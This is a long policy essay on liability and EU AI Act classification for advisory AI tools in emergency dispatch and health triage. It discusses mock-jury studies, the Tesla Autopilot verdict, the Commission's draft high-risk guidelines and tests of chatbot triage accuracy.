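When an AI system caught what the radiologist had missed, the share of participants who sided against her rose by 16.6 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the AI missed it too, the share did not clearly change unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed anything. Telling participants that half of the AI's alerts were false removed the increase in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the share only from 78.7 to 73.1 percent, a drop that chance could easily explain.

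Error rates can also mislead a jury. In Copenhagen, only about 0.7 percent of the calls were cardiac arrests, so software that never gave an alert would have been wrong in about 0.7 percent of its all-clears. Such software would be useless, but its error rate would be lower than the 1 percent that helped the radiologist so much.

### When ignoring an alert becomes a legal risk

These results give staff a reason to follow alerts they believe are wrong, because a jury may blame them even for a reasonable refusal. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, were already wary of the legal risk when their assessment of a patient differed from the AI's.

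The legal pressure on a dispatcher depends on the tool. If she obeys a false cardiac arrest alert, whoever waits longer for an ambulance as a result will probably never find out why, and so won't sue. If she ignores a correct alert, the patient's family could sue, using the call recording and time-stamped log as evidence. The risk of a lawsuit therefore pushes her to obey. A prompt to divert a caller to a nurse has the opposite effect, because the caller she might harm is the one she diverts. In both cases, the legally cautious choice is to send an ambulance, which is expensive if every dispatcher does it every time. With a ranked list of waiting patients, somebody has to wait whatever she does, and following the software's order is easier to defend, even when she has good reasons to depart from it.

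A centre can reduce this pressure by keeping good records. More than four in five of the Copenhagen alerts were false, a higher rate than the one that helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. A figure like this would help a dispatcher in court, but only if her employer had measured it and was willing to produce it.

Liability may also depend on how staff use the tool. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that about 75 percent found her at fault if she had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, compared with about 53 percent if she had read it before and again after seeing the result. This gives centres a legal reason to have dispatchers decide before they see advice, at least where there is time. The evidence comes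 from one hypothetical case, and AJMC (2026) notes that it can't predict what happens in real ones.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A car crash has provided the clearest test of "the human is in charge" as a legal defence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

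McGee was clearly at fault, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to him. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These figures come from 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting from the American site Electrek.

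Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association similarly objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The three states' attorneys general have asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive part to three times the compensatory damages (about $129 million). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, so the award may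 be overturned.

If the jury's reasoning stands, an advisory label alone may not protect a provider from liability. The jurors divided responsibility by percentage, which let them hold the company liable for its own part while accepting that the person in charge had behaved badly. A provider would face much the same argument, that it misled the user, if its contract called its prompts advisory while its salespeople promised that dispatchers could trust them.

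The comparison has limits. McGee was an ordinary customer driving a car he had bought, while a dispatcher is a trained employee using software the centre chose. Autopilot also controls the car, whereas a prompt has no effect until someone acts on it. An American court might treat the prompt as information for a professional and never let a jury decide what percentage of the fault each party bears.

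### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, except for free and open-source software developed outside any business. Providers of new software covered by the directive will therefore no longer be able to argue that they sold a service and not a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires, and a court can consider how a system's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls.

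Under the directive, a contract can't exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the terms of sale has no effect on the family's claim. Someone else's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the family either. If a defective prompt and a careless dispatcher together caused a death, the family could claim the full amount from the provider, which could then try to recover part of it from the agency under national law.

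The family still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that the defect or link is likely. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions. Access to the software's logs might be the most useful part of the directive for a family that can't run a randomised trial.

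One wrong recommendation doesn't make software defective, though. The Copenhagen software missed fewer cardiac arrests than dispatchers did on their own, so its provider could reasonably argue that nobody was entitled to expect much better.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. Courts will probably have to settle whether a substantial update to an older system makes it a new product. Member states have until the same date to turn the new directive into national law. If a state is late, families have to rely on its existing law, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

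National law still largely governs claims that a dispatcher or agency was careless. The European Commission proposed EU rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Who should pay

The case for keeping liability with professionals is strongest in a consulting room. A surgeon examines the patient, has information that the software lacks, and can ignore its advice. Fear of a lawsuit may also stop her from accepting that advice without thinking. Medical Economics reports that 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs.

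Much of the case for holding the dispatcher liable fails in a dispatch centre. She may have eight seconds to decide, and her employer will usually pay any damages, so the threat of liability does little to make her more careful. She also can't fix the software, but the provider can, and it may learn of the same error from twenty centres that have each seen it only once.

Business groups object that more liability for providers could discourage useful products. The US Chamber of Commerce and others make this argument about the Benavides award (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Lawyers for injured people reply that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are real, and which is larger surely depends on the amount of liability. A provider can insure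 against a predictable number of claims, but a single $200 million award could put a small company out of business even if its software saves more people than it harms. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, although its sponsor may bring it back.

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, suggest a version of *enterprise liability* in which a hospital would be broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system, partly because medical AI can perform very differently from one place to another. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld information the hospital needed to adapt and monitor the software. This rule is attractive for dispatch too, because the agency chooses the threshold and the staffing, and a developer that wanted to avoid liability would have to hand over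 its error rates.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go further for some physical harms and replace lawsuits with a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Companies would pay according to a schedule, and injured people would lose the right to sue under state law. One of his reasons is that consumers have little incentive to avoid risky AI products. A 911 caller has even less control, since she doesn't choose the software and may not know that it exists. The daughter would get money sooner and have less to prove, but the amount would probably be smaller, and she might never see the records that a lawsuit could make public. Hogan's estate did sue, but the public still doesn't know what AMR paid.

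In the United States, immunity laws would make it hard to hold a dispatch agency liable. States wrote these laws partly so that cities wouldn't spend ambulance money on damages, and they are unlikely to repeal them because of AI. A legislature could keep the immunity for a dispatcher's judgment during a call but remove it where an agency started using software without testing how often it was wrong. This would give agencies a financial reason to test the software.

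## When regulators treat advice as part of the decision

Lawsuits come after harm, but a regulator can require a provider to test its software before any dispatcher uses it. The regulator can do this only if the rules cover the software, and the provider has an interest in not being covered. If the software is labeled advisory, the provider can argue that rules for risky decisions should not apply to it, because the software only recommends and a person decides.

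Whether that argument works depends on the wording of the rules. The European Union's AI Act is a good test because it names emergency calls, and because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss in some detail software that leaves the last step to a person. Suppose a provider sells a prompt like Seattle's to a dispatch centre in an EU country. When the daughter rings about her father's back pain, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests the nurse line, and the dispatcher is free to ignore it.

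### What depends on the classification

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI. It lets centres buy and use systems that it classes as *high-risk*, but puts much heavier duties on these than on most others. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out some of these duties. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance. The provider of the diversion prompt would therefore have to set an acceptable rate of wrong diversions, then test whether the software stayed below it. Article 10 requires the provider to use data that suit the people and place the software will serve. Calls from one region, in one accent, might not be enough for software used in another region.

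Article 9 also requires the provider to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If the instructions tell dispatchers to check every prompt, and the provider knows that its customers allow about eight seconds for each check, then accepting prompts unchecked is arguably a foreseeable misuse. The provider would then be partly responsible for addressing that risk. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider could tell buyers how long a proper check takes, but it can't control how many dispatchers they hire.

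None of this applies if the system is not classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, an exemption frees both the provider and the deployer from all the duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The provider only has to record, before the sale, why it thinks the system is exempt, and register the system in an EU database. If the system is not covered by the Act's list of risky uses, the provider doesn't have to do either. Providers make this assessment themselves, but national authorities can ask to see it and reject it, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules.

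Classification may also affect what callers are told. Since 2 August 2026, users have had to be told when they are interacting with an AI system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That rule would cover an agent like the one in New Orleans. The daughter, though, speaks only to a human dispatcher, so any duty under the Act to tell her about the prompt would probably have to come from the high-risk rules.

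The EU AI Act does not cover Seattle's prompts, even though Corti, which makes the software, is a Danish company. The Act applies to systems sold or put into service in the EU, to deployers based there, and to output used there. The same software could therefore fall under the Act in Copenhagen.

### Emergency calls are on the list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing, border control, the courts, and essential services such as health insurance. Point 5(d) covers AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, fire crews or ambulances, prioritize dispatches, or triage emergency patients.

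The European Commission published its draft guidelines on this list on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will presumably start from them. Details could still change. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the final text, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, says the Commission has promised it by the end of the year.

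One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system is close to the diversion prompt. The software transcribes the call live, compares it with data from earlier calls, and helps the call-taker judge how serious the situation is. The Commission describes this software as an assistant that enhances human decision-making, but still classes it as high-risk. In another example, software processes queued calls and alerts a call-taker to any that seem life-threatening. Although the call-taker decides whether to answer those calls first, the software is high-risk because it classifies calls as life-threatening or not.

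Both of these tools look for serious cases, while the diversion prompt looks for non-serious ones. This difference can hardly help the prompt's provider, because the software still has to evaluate the call.

The draft divides point 5(d) into five kinds of system. It describes two of them as systems for dispatching, or prioritising the dispatch of, "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This wording is confused, because triage systems are not dispatched. The examples make it clearer that point 5(d) covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department.

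A virtual assistant on a non-emergency line, such as Ava in Snohomish County, is harder to categorise. The Commission relies on EU telecoms law for the meaning of "emergency call", which covers people contacting an answering point by voice, text or video to get emergency relief. A complaint about fireworks doesn't fit that definition. But Ava also has to recognise the occasional real emergency and pass it to a person, and a regulator could reasonably consider that classifying emergency calls. The provider would answer that the line isn't meant for emergency calls. The draft has no example that settles the point.

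### Adding a person doesn't lower the class

The European Commission writes near the start of the draft that an advisory system's classification depends on whether its intended purpose includes a use on the high-risk list, and that involving a person doesn't change that purpose. A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The degree of human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor, such as preparing papers for someone else to assess.

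The reasoning is that Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider that adds a "reject" button has begun to meet that requirement, and it would be odd if doing so exempted the system from it.

This separates the claims that the word "advisory" combines. The Commission does not need to deny that the dispatcher decides, because who decides does not affect the classification. The claim that she should check the prompt becomes, roughly, a requirement that the system allow effective oversight. The classification has no bearing on who is to blame if the father dies.

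Human control matters at an earlier stage, when the Commission decides whether to add a new use to Annex III. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 7 lists the factors it must weigh, including how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override them, whether the people affected can opt out, and whether a bad outcome is easy to reverse. Harm to health never counts as easy to reverse for this purpose. An override can therefore count in favour of a whole type of use, but it can't take a single product off the list. This division seems sensible because officials looking at a whole field can ask for evidence that overrides work, whereas a single provider would mostly be vouching for its own customers.

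### Trying the four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Commission explains that an output lacks material influence when it has no impact on the substance of a decision, and so none on its outcome. The Act gives four conditions, any one of which is enough for the exemption. The Commission wants authorities to read all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

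The standard examples of a narrow procedural task are turning loose text into structured data, sorting documents by type, and finding duplicates. Software goes beyond this condition if it scores or ranks its material, or marks some of it as more useful. A prompt that marks a caller as suitable for the nurse line clearly goes beyond it.

The provider of the New Orleans agent could claim the exemption by saying that the agent only detects duplicates. In the draft's example, though, the software marks exact copies of attachments in a visa file, and it is exempt only if it doesn't filter out or hide anything. Two calls about crashes 200 metres apart aren't exact copies, and the agent does filter callers out.

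**Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A centre does not meet this condition merely by having dispatchers decide before they see the advice. Suppose the dispatcher marks the father for an ambulance, and only then does the software suggest the nurse line. The dispatcher has completed an assessment, but the Commission reads "improve" as verifying or refining a result, and an improvement may not alter the rights or protection of the person concerned. Replacing an ambulance with a phone call to a nurse does that. Having dispatchers decide first may well be a good safeguard against over-reliance, but the prompt remains high-risk, as it should, because following it can still deprive someone of an ambulance.

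**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Software can be exempt if it compares finished decisions with earlier ones and points out where they differ. Prompts during live calls plainly don't qualify, but Seattle's first use of Corti, to check completed calls, comes much closer. The Commission's example of an exempt tool looks for deviations in past decisions for quality assurance, without proposing outcomes in live cases or evaluating staff performance. So such software might be exempt if a centre used it to learn that its night shift rarely asks about breathing, but not if the centre used it to grade individual dispatchers in annual appraisals.

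This condition also requires "proper human review" before the software's comparison changes a past decision. The Commission comes closer to defining this than the policies Green examined do. Review is proper if it is meaningful and comprehensive, and if the reviewer considers both what the first person considered and the software's result. The software has to flag a discrepancy and give information about it. This describes fairly well what information a reviewer needs, but not how much time. Unfortunately, the definition is part of a condition that live advice can't meet.

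The provider's best argument is that the software performs a preparatory task, because "advisory" in everyday use means something close to "preparatory". The software gets things ready and the dispatcher decides. The Commission accepts as preparatory general background that helps a person decide, such as references to the relevant law and guidelines. But when software produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission holds that it "plays a decisive role" and can't be preparatory. A message that suggests the nurse line for this caller is a specific recommendation, while a page reminding the dispatcher of the centre's rules on back pain might not be.

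"Decisive" is too strong as a statement of fact. The Copenhagen alerts were specific, but they had no detectable effect on whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest. The Commission infers influence from the form of the output. This is partly justified because providers must classify a system before they put it on the market, when there may be no record of how dispatchers respond to it.

Two of the draft's examples are also in tension. Software that gives a clear recommendation on where to send firefighters during a wildfire is high-risk, even though it "supports staff" without replacing their judgment. Software that interprets weather data to help decide where to place fire crews before a probable fire is exempt, and the Commission mentions that analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm its output. A provider of diversion prompts will surely argue that its dispatchers do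 the same. A better basis for the distinction is that the weather software gives general intelligence before an emergency, while the wildfire software recommends what to do during one. The final guidelines would be harder to misuse if they didn't mention the commander's confirmation.

### Profiling closes the remaining gap

A listed system is always high-risk if it *profiles* people, even if the provider persuades an authority that its prompt is preparatory. The Act takes the term from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, and the Commission gives health as an example. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but using those groups to predict something about them may be.

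The diversion prompt uses what the daughter says about her father to estimate whether he is ill enough to need an ambulance, which looks very much like evaluating his health. The whole incident is his back pain, so the provider would have a weak argument if it objected that the software classifies an incident, not a person. That objection would be right for a call about a flooded road.

If this reading is correct, few tools that triage individual patients can use the exemptions, because triage means judging how ill somebody is. The exemptions would still cover software that deals with weather, vehicles or the layout of information. In the draft's example, a display that shows a commander the casualties' locations and body temperatures is exempt because it presents facts without evaluating them for triage. It would lose the exemption if it ranked the casualties by need.

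### Small print and separate modules

The Act defines a product's intended purpose by the provider's sales materials and statements as well as by its instructions. The European Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the provider's presentation promotes them. So a provider couldn't keep emergency calls out of the intended purpose just by banning triage in its terms if its sales team was showing dispatch managers how many ambulance trips the software would save.

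The same rule affects general-purpose systems. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

A dispatch centre can also become a provider under Article 25, which gives a deployer the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A supervisor who set up an ordinary office chatbot to advise her shift on which callers to divert could easily do this without realising it. The centre would then be responsible for the testing and documentation it might have expected from a vendor. Legal 500 notes that this year's amendments specify the information, technical access and assistance the original provider must then give, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for a breach.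 This helps, but few centres have staff who could use the technical access.

Splitting the product into modules doesn't avoid the high-risk rules either. One module might transcribe the call, a second extract symptoms, a third calculate a score, and a fourth turn the score into a message on the screen. The provider could describe the first two as clerical and the last as a display. The Commission would judge them together as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is separable and doesn't feed such an output. Transcription software may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules when a call-taker only reads the transcript, but within them when the transcript feeds the diversion prompt.

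### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July. For uses listed in Annex III, including emergency calls, they now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments among the reasons for the changes. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

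If a prompt legally counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's approval as one, it is high-risk under Article 6(1). The four exemptions are then unavailable, and the rules apply on a different timetable, from 2 August 2028.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public dispatch centre that switched on the diversion prompt in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied. A private ambulance company with the same software would have no deadline as long as the design stayed the same. It is unclear from the dates alone which rule covers a private contractor that runs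 a nurse line for a city.

A provider that learns its older prompt does badly on back pain may hesitate to redesign it, because a significant change would bring the whole system under the Act. Small corrections may not count as significant, so the provider has a reason to limit itself to those.

### Harmless tools and nominal reviewers

Companies have argued throughout that the high-risk rules are too demanding. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. They got 16 months for the Annex III uses. The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding, even though the law relies on those staff for oversight.

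The objection is strongest for tools whose mistakes are fairly harmless. A false cardiac arrest alert usually does little harm, yet the Act puts such alerts in the same class as a prompt that can leave a sick person without an ambulance. If a small company with a good alert stays out of the EU because of the paperwork, some people may die of arrests that the alert would have caught. The Act lets smaller companies use simplified documentation, and Article 9 requires test thresholds that suit the tool's purpose, but neither provision moves the alert into a less strictly regulated class.

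A broad rule can also push providers toward tools just outside its scope. The draft doesn't cover software that transcribes a difficult call and picks out relevant keywords, because that software doesn't evaluate the call. Suppose the transcript shows "back pain" in bold and "she says he went faint" in plain type. The software makes no recommendation, but someone designed it to treat one phrase as more important, and a dispatcher with eight seconds will read the bold one. I expect many products to move in this direction, and their influence may be harder to notice than a prompt's.

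Still, the narrower alternative, exempting any system when a person makes the final decision, is worse. The easiest way to comply would be to add a button marked "confirm". The exemption would cover the Swedish ranking tool, although it changed about a quarter of dispatchers' choices, and nearly every other product discussed here. Dispatchers would then have to catch errors in software that nobody had been required to test. Green's complaint about nominal oversight applies fully here.

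A third option is to regulate advisory AI according to its measured influence on staff. A provider could run a trial like the Danish and Swedish ones and ask for lighter duties if staff acted much the same with or without its advice. Lighter duties would then depend on evidence rather than on how the system is described. But the result may not hold at another centre, and a small average effect can hide a large effect on some callers.

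It seems best to keep the Commission's approach for the initial classification, when there is usually no evidence from trials, and to allow lighter treatment later if good trials support it. Article 6(6) of the Act allows this by letting the Commission add or modify exemptions where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Article 9 is less helpful because it requires tests of the system's performance but doesn't expressly require anyone to measure what dispatchers do with its advice.

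The table applies the three approaches to tools from earlier sections, as if a provider were selling each of them in the EU.

| Tool | Exempt if a person decides | The Commission's draft | Exempt if measured influence is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to divert a caller (Seattle) | Exempt | High-risk | Unknown, because nobody has published a measurement |
| Cardiac arrest alert (Copenhagen) | Exempt | High-risk | Possibly exempt: 2.6 points, not distinguishable from zero |
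| Ranking of waiting patients (Sweden) | Exempt | High-risk | Covered: 26.9 points |
| Agent for duplicate crash calls (New Orleans) | Covered, because no member of staff decides | Probably high-risk | The measure doesn't fit, because staff see no recommendation |
| Live transcript with keywords | Exempt | Outside the list, unless it feeds a prompt | Unknown |

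## When the advisory label matters, from minor suggestions to life and death

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a diversion prompt is high-risk whether or not the provider calls it advisory. In an American court, calling it advisory may help the provider defend against a product liability claim. The prompt is equally dangerous to a sick caller in both places, so the stakes of the software's output don't determine how much the label matters.

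An output is *consequential* if it changes what happens to someone. A label is consequential if it changes how carefully people treat the output, or what they have to do or pay when the output is wrong.

### The relabelling test

An advisory label matters if removing it would change how carefully anyone checks the output, what a law, contract or work rule requires, or who pays for a mistake, or if it would let an injured person get an explanation, an appeal or compensation that she can't get now. Removing the label here means deleting every statement that the output is only a recommendation, from the contract and the policy as well as the screen, while keeping the software, threshold, staff and workload the same.

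If the answer to all four questions is no, the label makes no difference, however dangerous the output is. For example, if aviation authorities renamed the resolution advisory in an airliner's cockpit a "resolution command", pilots would fly the same climb under the same duty, because the rules already require them to obey it.

The advisory label can also matter when a tool's output is unimportant. Suppose a county council must approve any software that makes decisions, but managers can buy software that only advises. A tool that suggests how to spell street names might then be in use within a week instead of six months, purely because its maker called it advisory.

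A label's effect on how careful people are is the hardest to predict. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) draws on earlier research on warnings, which found that disclaimers work only when people notice them, understand them and think them relevant to the decision. People who see the same warning on every answer may stop reading it. A statement that an answer may be inaccurate can even make people less careful, because some take it as a sign of honesty. Removing a label could therefore make people less careful, make them more careful or have no effect.

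A dispatch centre could measure whether the advisory label makes dispatchers more careful by showing the AI's recommendations on every call and adding "advisory, check before acting" on a random half. It would then compare how often dispatchers accept wrong recommendations with and without the label. The Danish and Swedish trials can't be used to estimate this effect because they varied the advice and not the label.

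### What raises the stakes

Six conditions raise the stakes:

- The harm is severe or irreversible.
- The advice has a high influence on what people do.
- Review is weak.
- Nobody checks the decision later, and the person affected can't appeal.
- The software repeats the same error across many cases.
- The people affected don't know that AI was involved.

Several of these combine by multiplication. A rough estimate of the damage is:

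people harmed = cases × share of advice wrong × influence of wrong advice × share not put right in time

Influence here counts only wrong recommendations. It rises when review is weak, because reviewers stop fewer errors. One very small number in the formula can offset large ones. Two hypothetical tools illustrate this. The first recommends drug doses, and a wrong dose kills the patient. The second recommends how long patients should stay in rehabilitation, and if it is wrong, a patient loses a week of care she needs.

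| | Dosing tool | Rehabilitation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong recommendations (5%) | 100 | 50,000 |
| Influence of wrong advice | 0.1 points | 20 points |
| Wrong actions it causes | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Put right in time | None | Half |
| Harm | One death in ten years | 5,000 lost weeks of care a year |

For each death the dosing tool causes, the rehabilitation tool deprives patients of 50,000 weeks of care. People can disagree about which is worse, but the rehabilitation tool's harm matters even though its individual mistakes are rarely fatal.

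The dosing tool looks fairly safe only because its influence is negligible, and that is hard to establish. If its true influence were 5 points, the tool would cause five deaths a year. Even the Copenhagen trial couldn't rule out an influence of that size on correct alerts. So the worse the possible harm, the more precise the evidence must be before an organisation can treat influence as negligible.

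The last two conditions also make the others worse. If twenty dispatchers each have different blind spots, a caller who rings again may get someone who recognises the problem, but if they all rely on software that misses it, the second call may well go like the first. Someone who doesn't know that software played a part has little reason to appeal or ask for a review of it, so the organisation is less likely to discover the error and the software goes on making it.

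These conditions make the output more dangerous. The advisory label adds to the danger when someone accepts it in place of another safeguard, such as testing. This is a version of Green's worry about nominal oversight.

### A suggested word

Suppose an email program suggests "fewer" where the writer typed "less". The program may have a lot of influence, because many people accept such corrections without thinking, and it may make the same mistake for millions of them. But the writer can read the sentence before she sends it and correct it afterwards, and the worst likely result is a clumsy email. If the company stopped calling the change a "suggestion", hardly anyone would write, pay or complain differently.

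The same function could be dangerous in an ambulance record. A program that changed "hypotension" to "hypertension" would record a patient's dangerously low blood pressure as high. The crew would have no reason to suspect the word, because it is spelled correctly.

### Health chatbots

A person who asks a chatbot about her symptoms makes the final decision. She can ignore the answer, and she often has plenty of time. But she usually lacks the skill to tell whether the answer is wrong.

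OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a service that draws on a user's medical records. The service is meant to "support, not replace" medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". According to the announcement, doctors helped shape how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. That comes close to triage, which falls between diagnosis and treatment and isn't mentioned in the disclaimer.

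*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health done soon after its launch in January. Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as race, sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency for each version. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52 percent), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

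Newspapers could easily overstate the 52 percent, because all 64 answers came from four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the software identified rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In another 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn main artery, the software never recommended too little urgency.

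When a man reported suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers, but it appeared in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which made him no safer. Users can't learn when to trust such an inconsistent safeguard.

OpenAI objected to the test. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that it "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". There is independent support for this. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the standard version of the same four emergency descriptions to six models and changed only the format:

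| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, forced to choose a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, forced to choose a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

Every error in the free answers fell in the 24-to-48-hour category. The researchers found that in those answers the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and had often said to go straight to an emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. A doctor who reviewed a sample judged most of the answers safe and didn't agree that the asthma case had to be an emergency. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. The two studies show that such advice can be wrong and that nobody has a reliable error rate for ordinary use.

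Newer models still sometimes recommend too little urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on breathing problems. In answers about high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 made this mistake in 4 of 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

People may also misuse good advice or never receive it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults imaginary medical problems and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or their usual methods, mostly internet searches. The chatbots alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent of cases. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important symptoms. Two users described a bleed around the brain in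 very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but users can still leave out symptoms when using better ones.

Often, no professional later checks the health advice a chatbot gives. KFF's *Poll* (2026), a March survey by the health research organisation, found that 32 percent of American adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. About 42 percent of those who wanted advice on physical health never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, though many of them may have had only minor illnesses such as colds. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) found, though, that more than half of recent users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor, so a clinician has a chance to correct what they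 read.

Even a low error rate matters when a chatbot has so many users. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week. If one in a thousand described an emergency, and the chatbot told one in ten of those to wait a day or two, 23,000 people a week would get dangerous advice, though many would go to hospital anyway. Both rates are invented for illustration.

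OpenAI's disclaimer probably matters more to the company than to the woman with chest pain. If the company removed it, users would probably behave much as they do now. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly write that such products work as "de facto triage tools" even with explicit disclaimers. The company's duties could change much more, because medical device rules depend heavily on what a maker says its product is for.

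### nH Predict

A chatbot user decides about her own care, but when an insurer uses software, someone else decides whether to keep paying for the patient's care. One such program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a rehabilitation centre. Its developer, naviHealth, is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer.

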